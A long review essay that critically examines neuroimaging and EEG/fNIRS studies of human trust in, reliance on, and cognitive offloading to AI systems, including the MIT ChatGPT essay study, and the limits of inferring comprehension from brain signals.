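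If the same is true of AI advice, a person's brain response to the advice on the screen may not predict whether they will follow it. Advice can also influence people long after they read it. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) gave people a single recommendation before they learned by trial and error which options paid best. The advice had a lasting effect, best explained by people valuing a result more highly if it came from the recommended option. Someone who learns this way would keep overrating an option recommended by an AI even when its results were no better than those of the alternatives. A brain recording made only when the advice appeared would miss most of this effect.

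### Teams of two people and an agent

Some researchers use fNIRS to study reliance in more natural settings. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), 38 students worked in pairs with a simulated AI agent. Each pair used past crime data for Denver to place pins on a map where police resources should go, and earned a bonus for the crimes the pins "caught". The two students sat in separate rooms and talked over a video call. The agent placed 12 pins in each of eight six-minute rounds. Either student could move these pins, and moving one counted as rejecting the agent's advice.

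The researchers varied how reliable the agent was and whether it explained itself. In the "high transparency" rounds, it gave its certainty and a reason for each pin. In the others, it gave no reason and listed its certainty as "unknown".

Average trust ratings fell by about 0.3 points when the agent gave no reasons, and by about as much when it was less reliable. Reliance hardly changed, with students leaving about a third of a pin fewer in place out of 12 in each case. Neither effect was significant (p = 0.09 for transparency and 0.12 for reliability), but the results are consistent with a drop of up to about three quarters of a pin. The measure was also imprecise because the students decided together. If one persuaded the other to move a pin, only the one who moved it counted as having rejected the advice. Still, the ratings responded more clearly than behaviour, so a signal that matched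 the ratings perfectly might predict little of what the students would do.

The fNIRS sensors covered 42 locations. When students did not see the agent's reasons, activity was higher at some sites in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the sides of the forehead, and lower in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline. Eloy and colleagues interpret this as students thinking harder and judging the agent's intentions less. But the students' ratings of mental demand did not rise significantly, and they had more text to read in the rounds with reasons.

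The effect of reliability was even less clear. One of the 42 locations showed a significant difference in oxygen-rich blood, and none showed one in oxygen-poor blood. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about two significant locations for each measure.

Eloy and colleagues also tested whether brain activity predicts acceptance. They compared the 15 seconds before a student moved one of the agent's pins with 15-second periods after the agent placed a pin that nobody moved. Dorsomedial activity was higher before rejections when the agent gave its reasons (p = 0.01) and when it was reliable (p < 0.01). The researchers suggest that students were examining the agent's advice more sceptically.

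They may well have been, but a student who is about to move a pin is also looking for a better place to put it, and perhaps talking to the other student and reaching for the mouse. The researchers tested four brain regions, two blood signals and apparently four conditions, which makes 32 tests. One or two of these would be significant by chance, so a p-value of 0.01 is not very strong evidence.

Even if the difference is real, it does not show that single decisions can be predicted, because the researchers averaged each student's rejections and acceptances before comparing them and did not train a program to classify single decisions. With at most 35 students in the comparison, the strongest result corresponds to an average difference of about half a standard deviation. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 70% of the students would have had higher activity before rejections, even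 after averaging over many pins. The signal for a single pin would be much noisier. The researchers nonetheless conclude in the abstract that predicting trust from the 15 seconds before a decision is feasible, while listing training a model to do so as a next step in the same article.

### Predicting reliance and overreliance

Eloy and colleagues would like an AI system to detect from brain activity when a user is about to accept a doubtful suggestion, and remind the user that its confidence in the suggestion is low. Such a system would need a classifier that recognises reliance in single decisions, and the classifier's accuracy would mean little without a baseline. If a student leaves 10 of the agent's 12 pins in place, a program that always predicts acceptance is right 83% of the time without using any brain data. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of acceptances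 and rejections, where guessing has an accuracy of 50%, or by reporting accuracy for each separately.

The classifier also has to work on people it was not trained on, and one of the workload classifiers described earlier did far worse on such people. An earlier experiment by Hirshfield and others, which Eloy and colleagues describe, was more encouraging. Participants made decisions in an imaginary survival situation, using information from another person who was secretly working with the researchers. The researchers trained a neural network on the fNIRS recordings of all participants but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for everybody. It recognised suspicion with an average accuracy of 76%.

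If suspicion was present in half of the test data, chance was 50% and the network did much better than guessing. But the participants were suspicious of a person, not an AI, and suspicion is not the same as rejecting advice.

Other researchers want to use brain activity to protect a team from an AI's mistakes. A collaborative brain-computer interface combines the EEG of several people, for example by giving more weight to those whose brain activity suggests confidence before they respond. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), 17 operators searched for targets in a virtual-reality drone task with one of two AI assistants, one fast but less accurate and the other slow but more accurate. The concern was that people would follow fast advice by reflex, while late advice would conflict with an opinion they had already formed. Because the assistants differed in both speed and accuracy, either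 could explain a difference in the operators' brain activity.

Even a perfect predictor of whether a person will accept AI advice would not detect overreliance. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a person accepts 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. A device that detected every acceptance would raise 85 alarms, 70 of them when the person was right to accept. To pick out the other 15, the system would need information about which advice was wrong, and it could use that information to correct the advice without brain recordings.

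In practice, an AI may be able to identify only which of its answers are uncertain. It could then show a warning with each of them, as the confidence labels described earlier do. Brain recordings would improve on this only by removing the warning for people who were going to check the answer anyway, and that benefit would have to justify the inconvenience of wearing a recording cap.

The recordings would be far more useful if they differed between accepting wrong advice and accepting right advice, for instance because people had a doubt they did not act on. None of the experiments on trust tested for this difference. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with false picture descriptions, but its readers missed too few errors to settle the question. In a proper test, each person would accept wrong advice dozens of times, right and wrong advice would look equally convincing, and the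 classifier would be tested on people whose recordings were not used to train it.

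## Reduced brain activity during AI use

Some researchers have looked for a general drop in brain activity while people work with AI, rather than a response to one piece of advice. News reports often treat such a drop as a sign that AI harms thinking. It could also be a sign of offloading, or leaving mental work to a tool.

### Offloading and overreliance

Offloading is often sensible. An accountant who offloads the addition of 500 invoices to a spreadsheet will probably make fewer mistakes. DFG's *Neural correlates of trust in human-AI interaction*, a project description from Germany's main research funder, lists freeing attention and working memory among the benefits of AI, if people rely on it neither too much nor too little.

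People can also overrely on AI while working hard. A radiologist may study a scan for ten minutes and still adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis. In the experiment with noisy photographs, participants were worse at resisting wrong advice when their workload was high. Someone who accepts advice without thinking will show the same brain activity whether the advice is right or wrong.

A drop in brain activity is therefore at most evidence of offloading. Whether the offloading was a mistake depends on how reliable the tool is and what the task was for. A company that needs a product description may not care who wrote it, but a student who leaves an essay to a chatbot misses the practice the essay was meant to provide.

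### Expert advice in the scanner

The claim that advice switches off parts of the brain is older than chatbots. In *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically "Offloads" Financial Decision-Making under Risk*, Engelmann, Capra and colleagues (2009) used fMRI to scan people while they chose between a guaranteed payment and a lottery, with or without a financial expert's recommendation. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the study had 24 participants, mostly undergraduates.

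When people had advice, activity in several brain regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex and part of the prefrontal cortex, depended less on the probability of winning. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that advice may "offload" the calculation of what each option is worth. *Brain off-loads decisions after financial advice* (Baker, 2009), in the staff newspaper of the researchers' university, described this more dramatically, saying that expert advice "may shut down areas of the brain responsible for decision-making processes".

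A brain region can respond less to probability without becoming less active on average. For example, as the chance of winning goes from 10% to 90%, a region's activity might rise from 1.0 to 2.0 without advice but only from 1.4 to 1.6 with advice. Its average activity is 1.5 in both cases. Engelmann and colleagues also found significant activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction when people had advice. Both areas are often active when people think about what someone else knows or intends, so participants may have been thinking about the expert instead of the odds.

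The experiment can't show overreliance either. Whether a safe payment is better than a lottery depends partly on how much risk a person likes, so the expert's advice couldn't be right or wrong.

### The MIT essay study

The best-known study of brain activity during AI use comes from the MIT Media Lab. In *Your brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 54 people while they wrote essays. One group of 18 used only ChatGPT for information, and another used Google without AI-generated answers (Scientific American, *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*). The third, "brain-only" group had no tools.

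Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, always with the same tool. Only 18 of the 54 took part in a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help and the brain-only participants used ChatGPT. In that session, everyone wrote about a topic they had already covered. The sessions took place over four months.

The main EEG measure was connectivity, a statistical estimate of how strongly the signal at one electrode influences the signal at another. Researchers often interpret strong connectivity as a sign that brain regions are exchanging information. Kosmyna and colleagues report that connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the brain-only group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when the ChatGPT users later wrote unaided. The researchers call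 this "cognitive debt", which implies that saving mental effort now causes problems later.

The ChatGPT users could have quoted poorly without any harm to their memory, because people remember sentences they have composed better than sentences they have pasted. The Google users, who had to write their own sentences, quoted about as well as the brain-only group (p = 1). This suggests that ChatGPT users left much of the composing to ChatGPT. Researchers could check whether their memory was also worse by testing them only on sentences they had written themselves.

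### Objections to the essay study

*Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a detailed critique of the study, questions how it counted connections. The study counted a connection as significant for one group if it was significantly stronger in that group than in another. This count doesn't measure either group's total connectivity. If connectivity is slightly stronger in group A for 80 pairs of electrodes and much stronger in group B for 20, the count is 80 to 20 in A's favor, even though the two groups' average connectivity may be equal.

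In the beta band, the ChatGPT group had a larger number of significant connections than the brain-only group, and in some bands it had stronger connectivity than the Google group. If outside help simply reduced brain activity, the ChatGPT group should have ranked last in every comparison.

Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses of variance on pairs of electrodes. About 50 of 1,000 such tests would be significant by chance alone. The researchers say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell which tests the correction covered or how strict it was.

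The sample of 54 people was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that the design needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but by the same calculation, a study with 54 people would have only about an even chance. When small studies find a significant effect, they tend to overestimate its size. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group.

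The preprint also contains several inconsistencies. It reports that 55 people completed the experiment but analyses 54, without explaining why. One figure includes a group that switched from no tools to Google, but the study design had no such group. The results section reports that, in the fourth session, former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than people who had just switched to ChatGPT, but the discussion reports the opposite. This contradiction affects the claim of lasting harm, which rests partly on former ChatGPT users' poor recall after the switch.

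Practice is another problem for that claim. Information Age's *Using ChatGPT can dull your brain* reports an objection by Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone of the University of South Australia. The former ChatGPT users wrote unaided only once, while the brain-only group had become familiar with the task over three sessions. Comparing the former ChatGPT users' unaided essay with the brain-only group's first essay would be fairer. If connectivity was similar in both, the former ChatGPT users had probably just missed the practice. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because their topic was no longer new to them. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding participants who write about a familiar topic with the same tool as before.

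The groups also used their eyes and hands differently. A ChatGPT user may spend much of the session reading, typing short requests and copying text, while someone without tools has to plan and type every sentence. Their EEGs would probably differ even if both were concentrating equally hard. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

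Kosmyna has rejected exaggerated accounts of the study. "We didn't find any brain rot," she told Tech & Learning (*Your Brain On ChatGPT*). Her statement responds to the headlines but does not address the methodological objections. *PAUSE*, a September 2026 paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, still cites the study as a preprint.

*PAUSE* also cites behavioral evidence about learning from an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Other changes over those years may have contributed, but supervised tests measure what students know much more directly than EEG connectivity does.

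### Copilot and prefrontal activity

*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (Russell, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the same people with and without an AI assistant, so differences in writing ability between groups could not affect the result. Twenty people aged 18 to 25 did four kinds of task in Microsoft Word, each once with Copilot and once without. They answered reading questions from the SAT (the American college admission test), planned an event, wrote a poem and explained why a film or album was their favourite.

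Participants reported less workload and more enjoyment with Copilot on the more objective tasks, and they performed better. They also reported less workload and more enjoyment when they wrote poems with it, but the poems were no better. They reported no benefit for the personal reflection, presumably because Copilot had no information about why they liked the film.

The researchers expected Copilot to reduce prefrontal activity on the objective tasks. They used fNIRS sensors on both sides of the forehead to measure slow waves in blood oxygen, which last about 14 to 50 seconds each and tend to weaken when the cortex is active. Copilot did not detectably change these waves, heart rate, heart rate variability or the skin's electrical activity.

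These results do not establish that brain activity stayed the same. Russell and colleagues had to exclude six people from the fNIRS analysis, four of them because of noisy signals. With the remaining 14, they had a good chance of detecting a difference within one task only if it was about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The measure did differ between tasks, so it was sensitive to at least some changes in what people were doing. Participants may also have replaced one kind of work with another, since they had to write requests to Copilot and decide what to do with the replies. (Two of the six authors work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot.)

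The Copilot result shows that people can report less workload without a measurable drop in prefrontal activity. It doesn't contradict the MIT study, because that study used a different signal, recorded it from more of the head and compared longer pieces of writing.

### Hints, collaboration and finished answers

The effect of AI may also depend on how people use it. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (Khurana and Liew, 2026) tested three ways of using ChatGPT with 48 students at a Texas high school. The tutor mode gave hints but no final answer, the collaborator mode explained an approach and gave the answer, and the solver mode gave only the solution.

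The two researchers scored how students got started, how they worked through the questions and how stressed they seemed. These scores differed significantly between the three modes, but the EEG measurements did not. The researchers call the study exploratory, and its equipment could easily have missed a real difference. The headband had two active electrodes above the eyes, where the electrical signal from blinks is strongest, and a reference electrode between them. Subtracting the reference removes interference common to all three electrodes, along with any brain activity they share.

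The questions with and without AI also differed in difficulty. In one quiz, students calculated the area of a circular path on their own and then used AI for a harder problem about a triangle inside a circle. The article also reports 12 participants in each of three task orders, which adds up to 36 people, not 48.

Khurana and Liew mention other research in which design students who used AI tools were more creative and, according to their EEG, concentrated better. Using AI therefore does not necessarily reduce mental engagement, though general EEG measures of concentration are hard to interpret for the same reasons as measures of disengagement.

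### Dividing a display between a person and an AI

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin use a narrower measure, the amount of attention or memory a person devotes to a particular part of a task. Their method works because each half of the brain processes the opposite half of the visual field. Feldmann-Wüstefeld (2026), in *Measuring trust in AI with neural markers of cognitive offloading*, explains that experimenters can therefore assign one half of a display to the person and the other half to the AI, and see from the EEG how the work is divided.

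They use two event-related potentials, both calculated in the same way:

marker = voltage opposite the relevant side − voltage on the same side

The N2pc occurs about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a display appears and is larger when a person directs more attention to an object on one side. The contralateral delay activity (CDA) follows it, lasts as long as people hold objects in memory, and grows with the number of objects until memory is full. *Visual Search Elicits the Electrophysiological Marker of Visual Working Memory* found the N2pc during a search task, followed by a CDA-like signal that lasted until at least 900 milliseconds. Both markers are differences between the two halves of the brain, so anything that affects both halves equally, such as general drowsiness, largely cancels out.

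*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence with the N2pc component* (Wiese and Feldmann-Wüstefeld, 2026) used the first marker, the N2pc, in a visual search task. *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention (N2pc)* (Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese, 2026) describes the procedure. When working alone, participants reported the orientation of a target line. With the "AI", which was actually a simple algorithm, they saw a suggested answer and confirmed or overruled it. The N2pc was largest when participants worked alone, and it was smaller with a highly reliable AI than with an unreliable one. People seem to have attended less to the target when they could depend on the suggestion, but they still attended to it somewhat even with the reliable AI.

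In the memory task, participants have to notice whether an object has changed between two displays. When they work alone, they need to remember only the objects on one side. When they work with the AI, it is assigned the other side. Someone who trusts it completely should still remember only their own side, so their CDA should be as large as when they work alone. If they also memorise objects on the AI's side, both halves of the brain are active and the difference between them, which the CDA measures, shrinks. A smaller CDA is therefore a sign of less offloading, unlike a smaller N2pc, which is a sign of more.

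A hypothetical example shows how this works and how it can mislead. Suppose each remembered object adds 0.5 microvolts, ignoring the sign, to the signal recorded on the opposite side of the head.

| What the person remembers | Own side | AI's side | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| all their own objects | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| their own and one of the AI's | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| two on each side | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| only two of their own | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

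The second person is checking the AI, while the fourth is not monitoring the AI's side and has become careless about their own, yet both have the same CDA. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure how well each person detects changes on their own side and how often they catch the AI's mistakes.

Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2025), in *Measuring Trust in Artificial Intelligence with the contralateral delay activity (CDA)*, used an AI that was right 90% of the time. The CDA was smaller than when participants worked alone, which suggests that they memorised objects on the AI's side too. In a second experiment, the CDA fell further when the AI became less accurate. When the AI's accuracy recovered, the CDA recovered in only some participants. *Implicit neural measures of trust in artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern, in which the CDA rose while the AI was proving reliable,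 fell when the AI began to fail and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The CDA never became as large as when people worked alone.

The researchers present the CDA as a measure of trust, but one result from the 2025 study doesn't fit. People who reported the most trust had the smallest CDA with the AI, so by this measure they offloaded the least. Perhaps they were less careful about their own side, like the fourth person in the table, or the questionnaire and the CDA measure different things. It seems safer to treat the CDA as a measure of how people divide their memory between the two sides.

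Offloading completely to this AI isn't necessarily a mistake either. A person who never checked an AI that was 90% accurate would accept a wrong answer one time in ten, but might still do better than someone who tried to remember both sides and lost track of their own.

### Separating offloading from other explanations

An AI tool can reduce brain activity even when people don't leave decisions to it. For example, it might remove clutter from a screen, change what people do, or bore them. Testing each of these explanations requires a different comparison.

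| Other explanation | Why brain activity might fall | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task | there is less to search for or remember | an equally simple display without an AI |
| Different task | reading and copying replace planning and typing | the same display and key presses with a more or less reliable AI |
| Boredom | the person pays less attention to everything | performance on the part that remains the person's job |

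The MIT study included none of these comparisons. It could have had half of the participants edit an essay by another person, described either as a person's work or as ChatGPT's, which would at least have kept the reading and typing similar. The Copilot study removed differences between people, but using Copilot still changed what participants had to do.

Changing only the AI's reliability, as in the Berlin experiments, is the best way to rule out the possibility that the task itself became easier or different, because participants see the same kind of display and have the same choices. An unreliable AI makes more mistakes for them to overrule, so researchers should compare only trials on which the AI was right. Boredom is harder to rule out, because a reliable AI may be duller to work with, and any loss of attention to the target would reduce the N2pc. If participants also became worse at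 their own part of the task, boredom would be more likely than selective offloading.

Some experiments measure offloading without recording brain activity, by letting people choose how much of a task to do themselves. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, 26 people decided how many moving targets to track. They chose an average of 3.42 when working alone and 2.68 when a computer partner could track the rest, about a fifth fewer. In *Cognitive Offloading in the Age of AI*, Thum and Papenmeier gave 198 people arithmetic problems in a choice/no-choice design, where people decide whether to use the tool in one part but not in the other. The no-choice part can show how well each person does with and without the tool, and so whether their free choices were sensible.

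EEG adds little in tasks like these, because the choice is already visible. It is more useful when someone is supposed to check an AI's suggestions but their behaviour looks the same whether or not they do. For example, an operator who confirms 50 correct suggestions in a row may have examined all of them or none, and a marker such as the N2pc, averaged over those trials, could help distinguish the two cases.

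## Whether a neural signal can measure understanding

If a brain recording could show that someone had misunderstood an explanation, an AI system could rephrase it before the person acted on the advice. The argument for using brain recordings this way has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The signal changes when comprehension changes.
2. Little else changes it.
3. Both statements hold for this person and this task.
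4. The signal therefore shows whether this person has comprehended the explanation.

The conclusion is reasonable if the premises are true, but most experiments on AI advice don't establish even the first one. For example, air traffic controllers had a lower workload index when they saw a heatmap, but nobody tested whether they understood it.

### Brain activity and correct answers

One objection to the first premise is that a signal may reflect how people approach a problem rather than whether they get it right. Bartley, Riedel and colleagues (2019), in *Brain activity links performance in science reasoning with conceptual approach*, used fMRI to scan 107 students who had just finished a university physics course. The students answered questions about objects at rest or in motion, and the wrong options matched common misconceptions. Activity in visual and attention areas rose with question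 difficulty, but the researchers found no reliable difference in brain activity between right and wrong answers.

They then grouped students who gave similar answers and compared three of the groups. Two groups got 77% and 73% of the questions right, and their mistakes came from one or two misconceptions. The third got 53% right and mixed five misconceptions. Brain activity in the third group differed from that in each of the other two, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. Bartley and colleagues conclude that activity depends on how students think, not on how accurate they are. The third group was also the least accurate, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of accuracy. Still, a student who consistently applies a wrong theory may show similar activity to one who applies the right theory, and a reader who has confidently misread an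 explanation may show similar activity to one who has understood it.

The best reply is that the overall activity level is a crude measure and its fine-grained pattern may reveal more. Cetron, Connolly and colleagues (2019), in *Decoding individual differences in STEM learning from functional MRI data*, tested this with 14 engineering students and 14 novices. In the scanner, participants looked at 24 photographs of structures such as bridges and lampposts and thought about the forces on a marked part. The structures belonged to three engineering categories, which the researchers never mentioned. Each looked like at least one structure from another category, so appearance alone was a poor guide to category.

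For each participant, an algorithm grouped brain areas with similar patterns into networks. A classifier then sorted the structures into the three categories using each network's activity, and its accuracy on the best network became the person's neural score. Engineering students averaged 77% and novices 70%. People whose score was one standard deviation higher did 0.38 standard deviations better on tests of physics and engineering concepts (p = 0.007). Two simpler neural scores, one based on overall activity level, did not significantly predict the test results.

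The absolute scores are hard to interpret, and a score of 70% does not mean that someone has grasped 70% of the material. Guessing among three equally common categories would be right a third of the time, yet novices who did not know the categories scored 70%. Choosing each person's best network after seeing the results also raises everybody's score.

The results were stronger in a real course. In *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students*, Meshulam, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2021) followed 20 students through an introductory programming course at Princeton University. At the start, none could answer any of the exam questions. Over the semester, they watched more than three hours of lecture videos in the scanner. The researchers measured each student's "alignment", which is how closely the student's activity pattern in a brain region resembled the average pattern of the other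 students.

Students with higher alignment during the lectures did better on the final exam. The correlation was 0.75 in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and 0.62 in the angular gyrus. With 20 students, the 95% interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.46 to 0.90, and the true value is probably lower than 0.75 because the hippocampus had the highest correlation of the eight regions tested. Alignment could also predict exam results without measuring comprehension of the lectures, if diligent students both watched the videos attentively and studied more at home.

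To deal with this objection, Meshulam and colleagues compared different answers by the same student. Students took the exam in the scanner, answering 16 questions aloud. Their answers tended to be better on questions where their brain patterns were closer to those of their classmates or of graduate students in computer science. Diligence can't easily explain this, but these within-student correlations were much smaller. Among the regions chosen in advance, the highest was 0.28, in the anterior cingulate cortex, and the correlation with classmates' patterns in the hippocampus was only 0.16. People who answer correctly also tend to say similar things, so some of the similarity in brain activity may have come from similar speech. The researchers controlled for the length of the answers, but that does not remove this problem.

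In *Tripartite organization of brain state dynamics underlying spoken narrative comprehension*, people whose brain activity changed in step with that of the best performers understood a spoken story better, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.37 for two brain states. According to the preprint *Neural patterns reflect conceptual grasp of novice students*, fMRI patterns track physics concepts that students have learned in a single lesson and lab activity, which is closer to the time someone might spend with an AI explanation. Together, these studies are good evidence that comprehension can be associated with measurable brain activity, but they don't show how confidently anyone can infer comprehension from that activity.

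### Reverse inference

Reverse inference means concluding from observed brain activity that a particular mental process took place. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), described an "epidemic" of such reasoning. Researchers would find activity in a region, note that other studies had found it there during some process, and conclude that their own participants had engaged in that process. This is not logically valid, just as a wet street does not prove that it has rained. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

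P(U | S) = P(S | U) × P(U) ÷ [P(S | U) × P(U) + P(S | not U) × P(not U)]

Suppose a neural signal appears in 80% of readers who understand an explanation and 50% of those who don't. If a reader was equally likely to understand or not, the probability that they understood, given the signal, is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25), or about 62%. This result depends heavily on how likely the reader was to understand before the signal was measured.

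| Chance of understanding before the recording | If the signal appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 9% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 80% | 86% | 62% |

Readers of an easy explanation who don't show the signal are as likely to have understood it as readers of a harder explanation who do show the signal.

A neural signal can differ between groups with a very low p-value and still be weak evidence about an individual reader. Suppose researchers tested 200 readers who understood an explanation and 200 who didn't, and the signal appeared in 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. The difference would be significant far beyond p = 0.001, leaving no serious doubt that the groups differ. But if a reader had a 50% chance of having understood before the test, detecting the signal would raise that probability only to 62%.

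Poldrack estimated how strongly activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, indicates that someone is processing language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%). Activity there multiplies the odds of language processing by about 2.3, raising a 50% probability to 69%. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. The factor was 4.5 for a cube-shaped region 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide, so activity in the smaller region was more informative. This is discouraging for EEG, because each electrode picks up a mixture of activity from a large part of the brain.

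A neural signal can have causes that researchers overlook for years. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes how researchers interpreted activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict because early experiments had found it in tasks with conflicting information. Later work showed that physical or mental effort activates the same area even without conflict. A person trying hard to follow a confusing explanation might therefore show the same activity as someone who has noticed that the explanation contradicts the AI's answer.

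Two people may have similar brain activity partly because they hear the same voice and look at the same screen. *Learning with others* cites an EEG experiment with four students and their teacher in which students learned more when their alpha rhythms were more closely coordinated with other people's. But *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses* argues that such synchrony does not measure whether people share the same information.

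A defender of reverse inference can reply that researchers need to rule out only the causes that could plausibly differ between readers in the same experiment. If everyone reads the same sentence on the same screen, differences in wording and brightness can't explain the result. Researchers can also combine signals. If a reader has a 50% chance of understanding, observing two independent signals, each present in 80% of readers who understand and 50% of those who don't, would raise that probability to 72%. Observing five would raise it to 91%. But the signals are unlikely to be independent, because alertness, for instance, may affect all of them.

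Behavioural evidence can also strengthen the inference. Poldrack discusses a study in which researchers inferred emotion from brain activity during moral dilemmas and used response times to support the inference. When a dilemma involved harming someone personally, such as pushing a person off a bridge to save others, people took longer to call the act appropriate than to reject it. For impersonal dilemmas, the pattern was reversed. The response times make it more plausible that emotion was involved, but part of the support then comes from behaviour rather than from the brain.

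### From one task to another

Florian Hutzler showed that reverse inference can work well when researchers know how a brain region behaves in the very task they are studying. In his reply, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) agreed with this analysis but objected that researchers usually rely on reverse inference when a task is new and they don't know what to expect.

A signal calibrated on physics lectures may not work for explanations of AI advice such as saliency maps, and one calibrated on saliency maps may not work for a chatbot's prose. Lu found the same limit in theta patterns for workload. The direction of an effect can also differ between brain regions. In *Dimensionality and Topological Stability of Neural Representations in the Human Brain*, a study of a university course, students who did better had activity patterns that varied in fewer independent ways in the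 angular gyrus but in more ways in part of the temporal lobe.

Researchers could calibrate the signal separately for each task and perhaps for each person. A hospital that uses the same diagnostic system every day could do this, but it would need recordings that include cases where doctors failed to understand the system's explanations. It might also have to recalibrate whenever the explanations changed.

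Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. The predictive kind requires only that brain activity be a reliable sign of a mental process, as a rash can be a sign of measles. For the functional kind, the activity must carry out the process. Weiskopf warns that researchers often present evidence for the first as if it established the second. Classifiers can also use activity that is not part of the process. One study decoded responses to reinforcement from 30% of the small blocks into which the scanner divided the brain.

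A comprehension detector only has to predict understanding, but if its predictions work for unknown reasons, they can fail when circumstances change. Suppose people who understand a saliency map tend to study it longer, and a classifier learns to recognise long viewing. It would do well in the original experiment, but it would miss experts who understand a map at a glance and would wrongly classify confused readers who stare at the map as understanding it.

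To apply the physics and programming results to AI advice, researchers would need to give a prediction test after each explanation and compare people who passed with people who failed after reading the same explanation. Otherwise a classifier could learn which explanations were easy. The classifier should also work on people and explanations that weren't in its training data. Meshulam and colleagues had more than three hours of lecture recordings per student, while an explanation may take 20 seconds to read. Few workplaces have room for an MRI scanner, so researchers would also have to find the signal in EEG or fNIRS.

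### Calibration against behaviour

To find out whether a neural signal measures comprehension, researchers have to compare it with a behavioural test. The test alone would have been enough if the two agree, and it is hard to see why anyone should rely on the signal if they don't.

A neural score can show a smaller difference between trained students and novices than a written test does. In the experiment by Cetron and colleagues, the neural scores of engineering students and novices differed by 7 percentage points. Twenty of the 28 participants also took a standard multiple-choice physics test, which was much cheaper, and on it the groups differed by 43 points (79% and 36%).

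Levin and Aharon argue that reverse inference can't exceed the limits of behavioural methods even in principle. They rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states. On this view, a brain pattern indicates comprehension only because people who have it can do what people who comprehend can do. On the rival view, type identity, comprehension is a particular kind of brain state, and a scan might find it where no behavioural test could, but Levin and Aharon consider this view untenable. Their argument is only about what is possible in principle, so brain data could still make some things easier to find out.

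A measure can become better than the one used to calibrate it. The first reason to trust thermometers was that their readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and people now trust them when the two disagree. Researchers could likewise come to trust a neural signal over the comprehension test used to calibrate it if the signal predicted later performance better. For example, among readers who pass a short comprehension test, those who lack the signal might make more mistakes with the AI a month later than those who show it. The signal would then have detected something the test missed.

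There is some evidence that neural measures can add information that behavioural tests miss. *Transfer from spatial education to verbal reasoning and prediction of transfer* reports that a school curriculum based on spatial thinking improved verbal reasoning, and that changes in the brain predicted learning outcomes better than tests and grades did. Georgetown University's *Taking Neuroscience to School* therefore suggests that traditional tests may measure learning less accurately than brain scans. But researchers still measure improvement in verbal reasoning through behaviour, and predicting who will benefit from a course is different from detecting whether someone has understood a particular explanation.

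The more practical arguments for a neural measure are that it could run continuously, wouldn't interrupt people and might give a warning before they make a mistake, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Possible advantage | Evidence needed | Simpler method it should beat |
|---|---|---|
| continuous measurement | the signal changes soon after the sentence that a reader misunderstands | eye tracking that shows where people reread |
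| no interruption | people do as well as with comprehension questions and save time overall, including the time to fit the cap | one prediction question |
| early warning | the signal differs before people accept wrong advice and before they accept right advice | response time and stated confidence |

### Adapting help to EEG workload

In *Online EEG-Based Workload Adaptation of an Arithmetic Learning Environment*, Walter, Rosenstiel and colleagues (2017) tested a system that continuously measures learners' workload and adjusts the difficulty of exercises to match. They taught people addition in base 8, where 5 + 3 is written as 10. During the exercises, a model trained on EEG recordings of ten other people estimated each learner's workload, and the system made the exercises harder when the estimate was low and easier when it was high. For a control group, the system used only their answers,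 making the exercises harder after five right answers in a row and easier after three wrong answers in a row.

The 13 people in the EEG group improved by an average of 3.54 points on an 11-question test, and the 11 people in the control group improved by 3.45. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the individual scores, extends more than two points in either direction. The experiment therefore can't rule out a substantial advantage for either method, but it gives no reason to prefer the one that requires an EEG cap.

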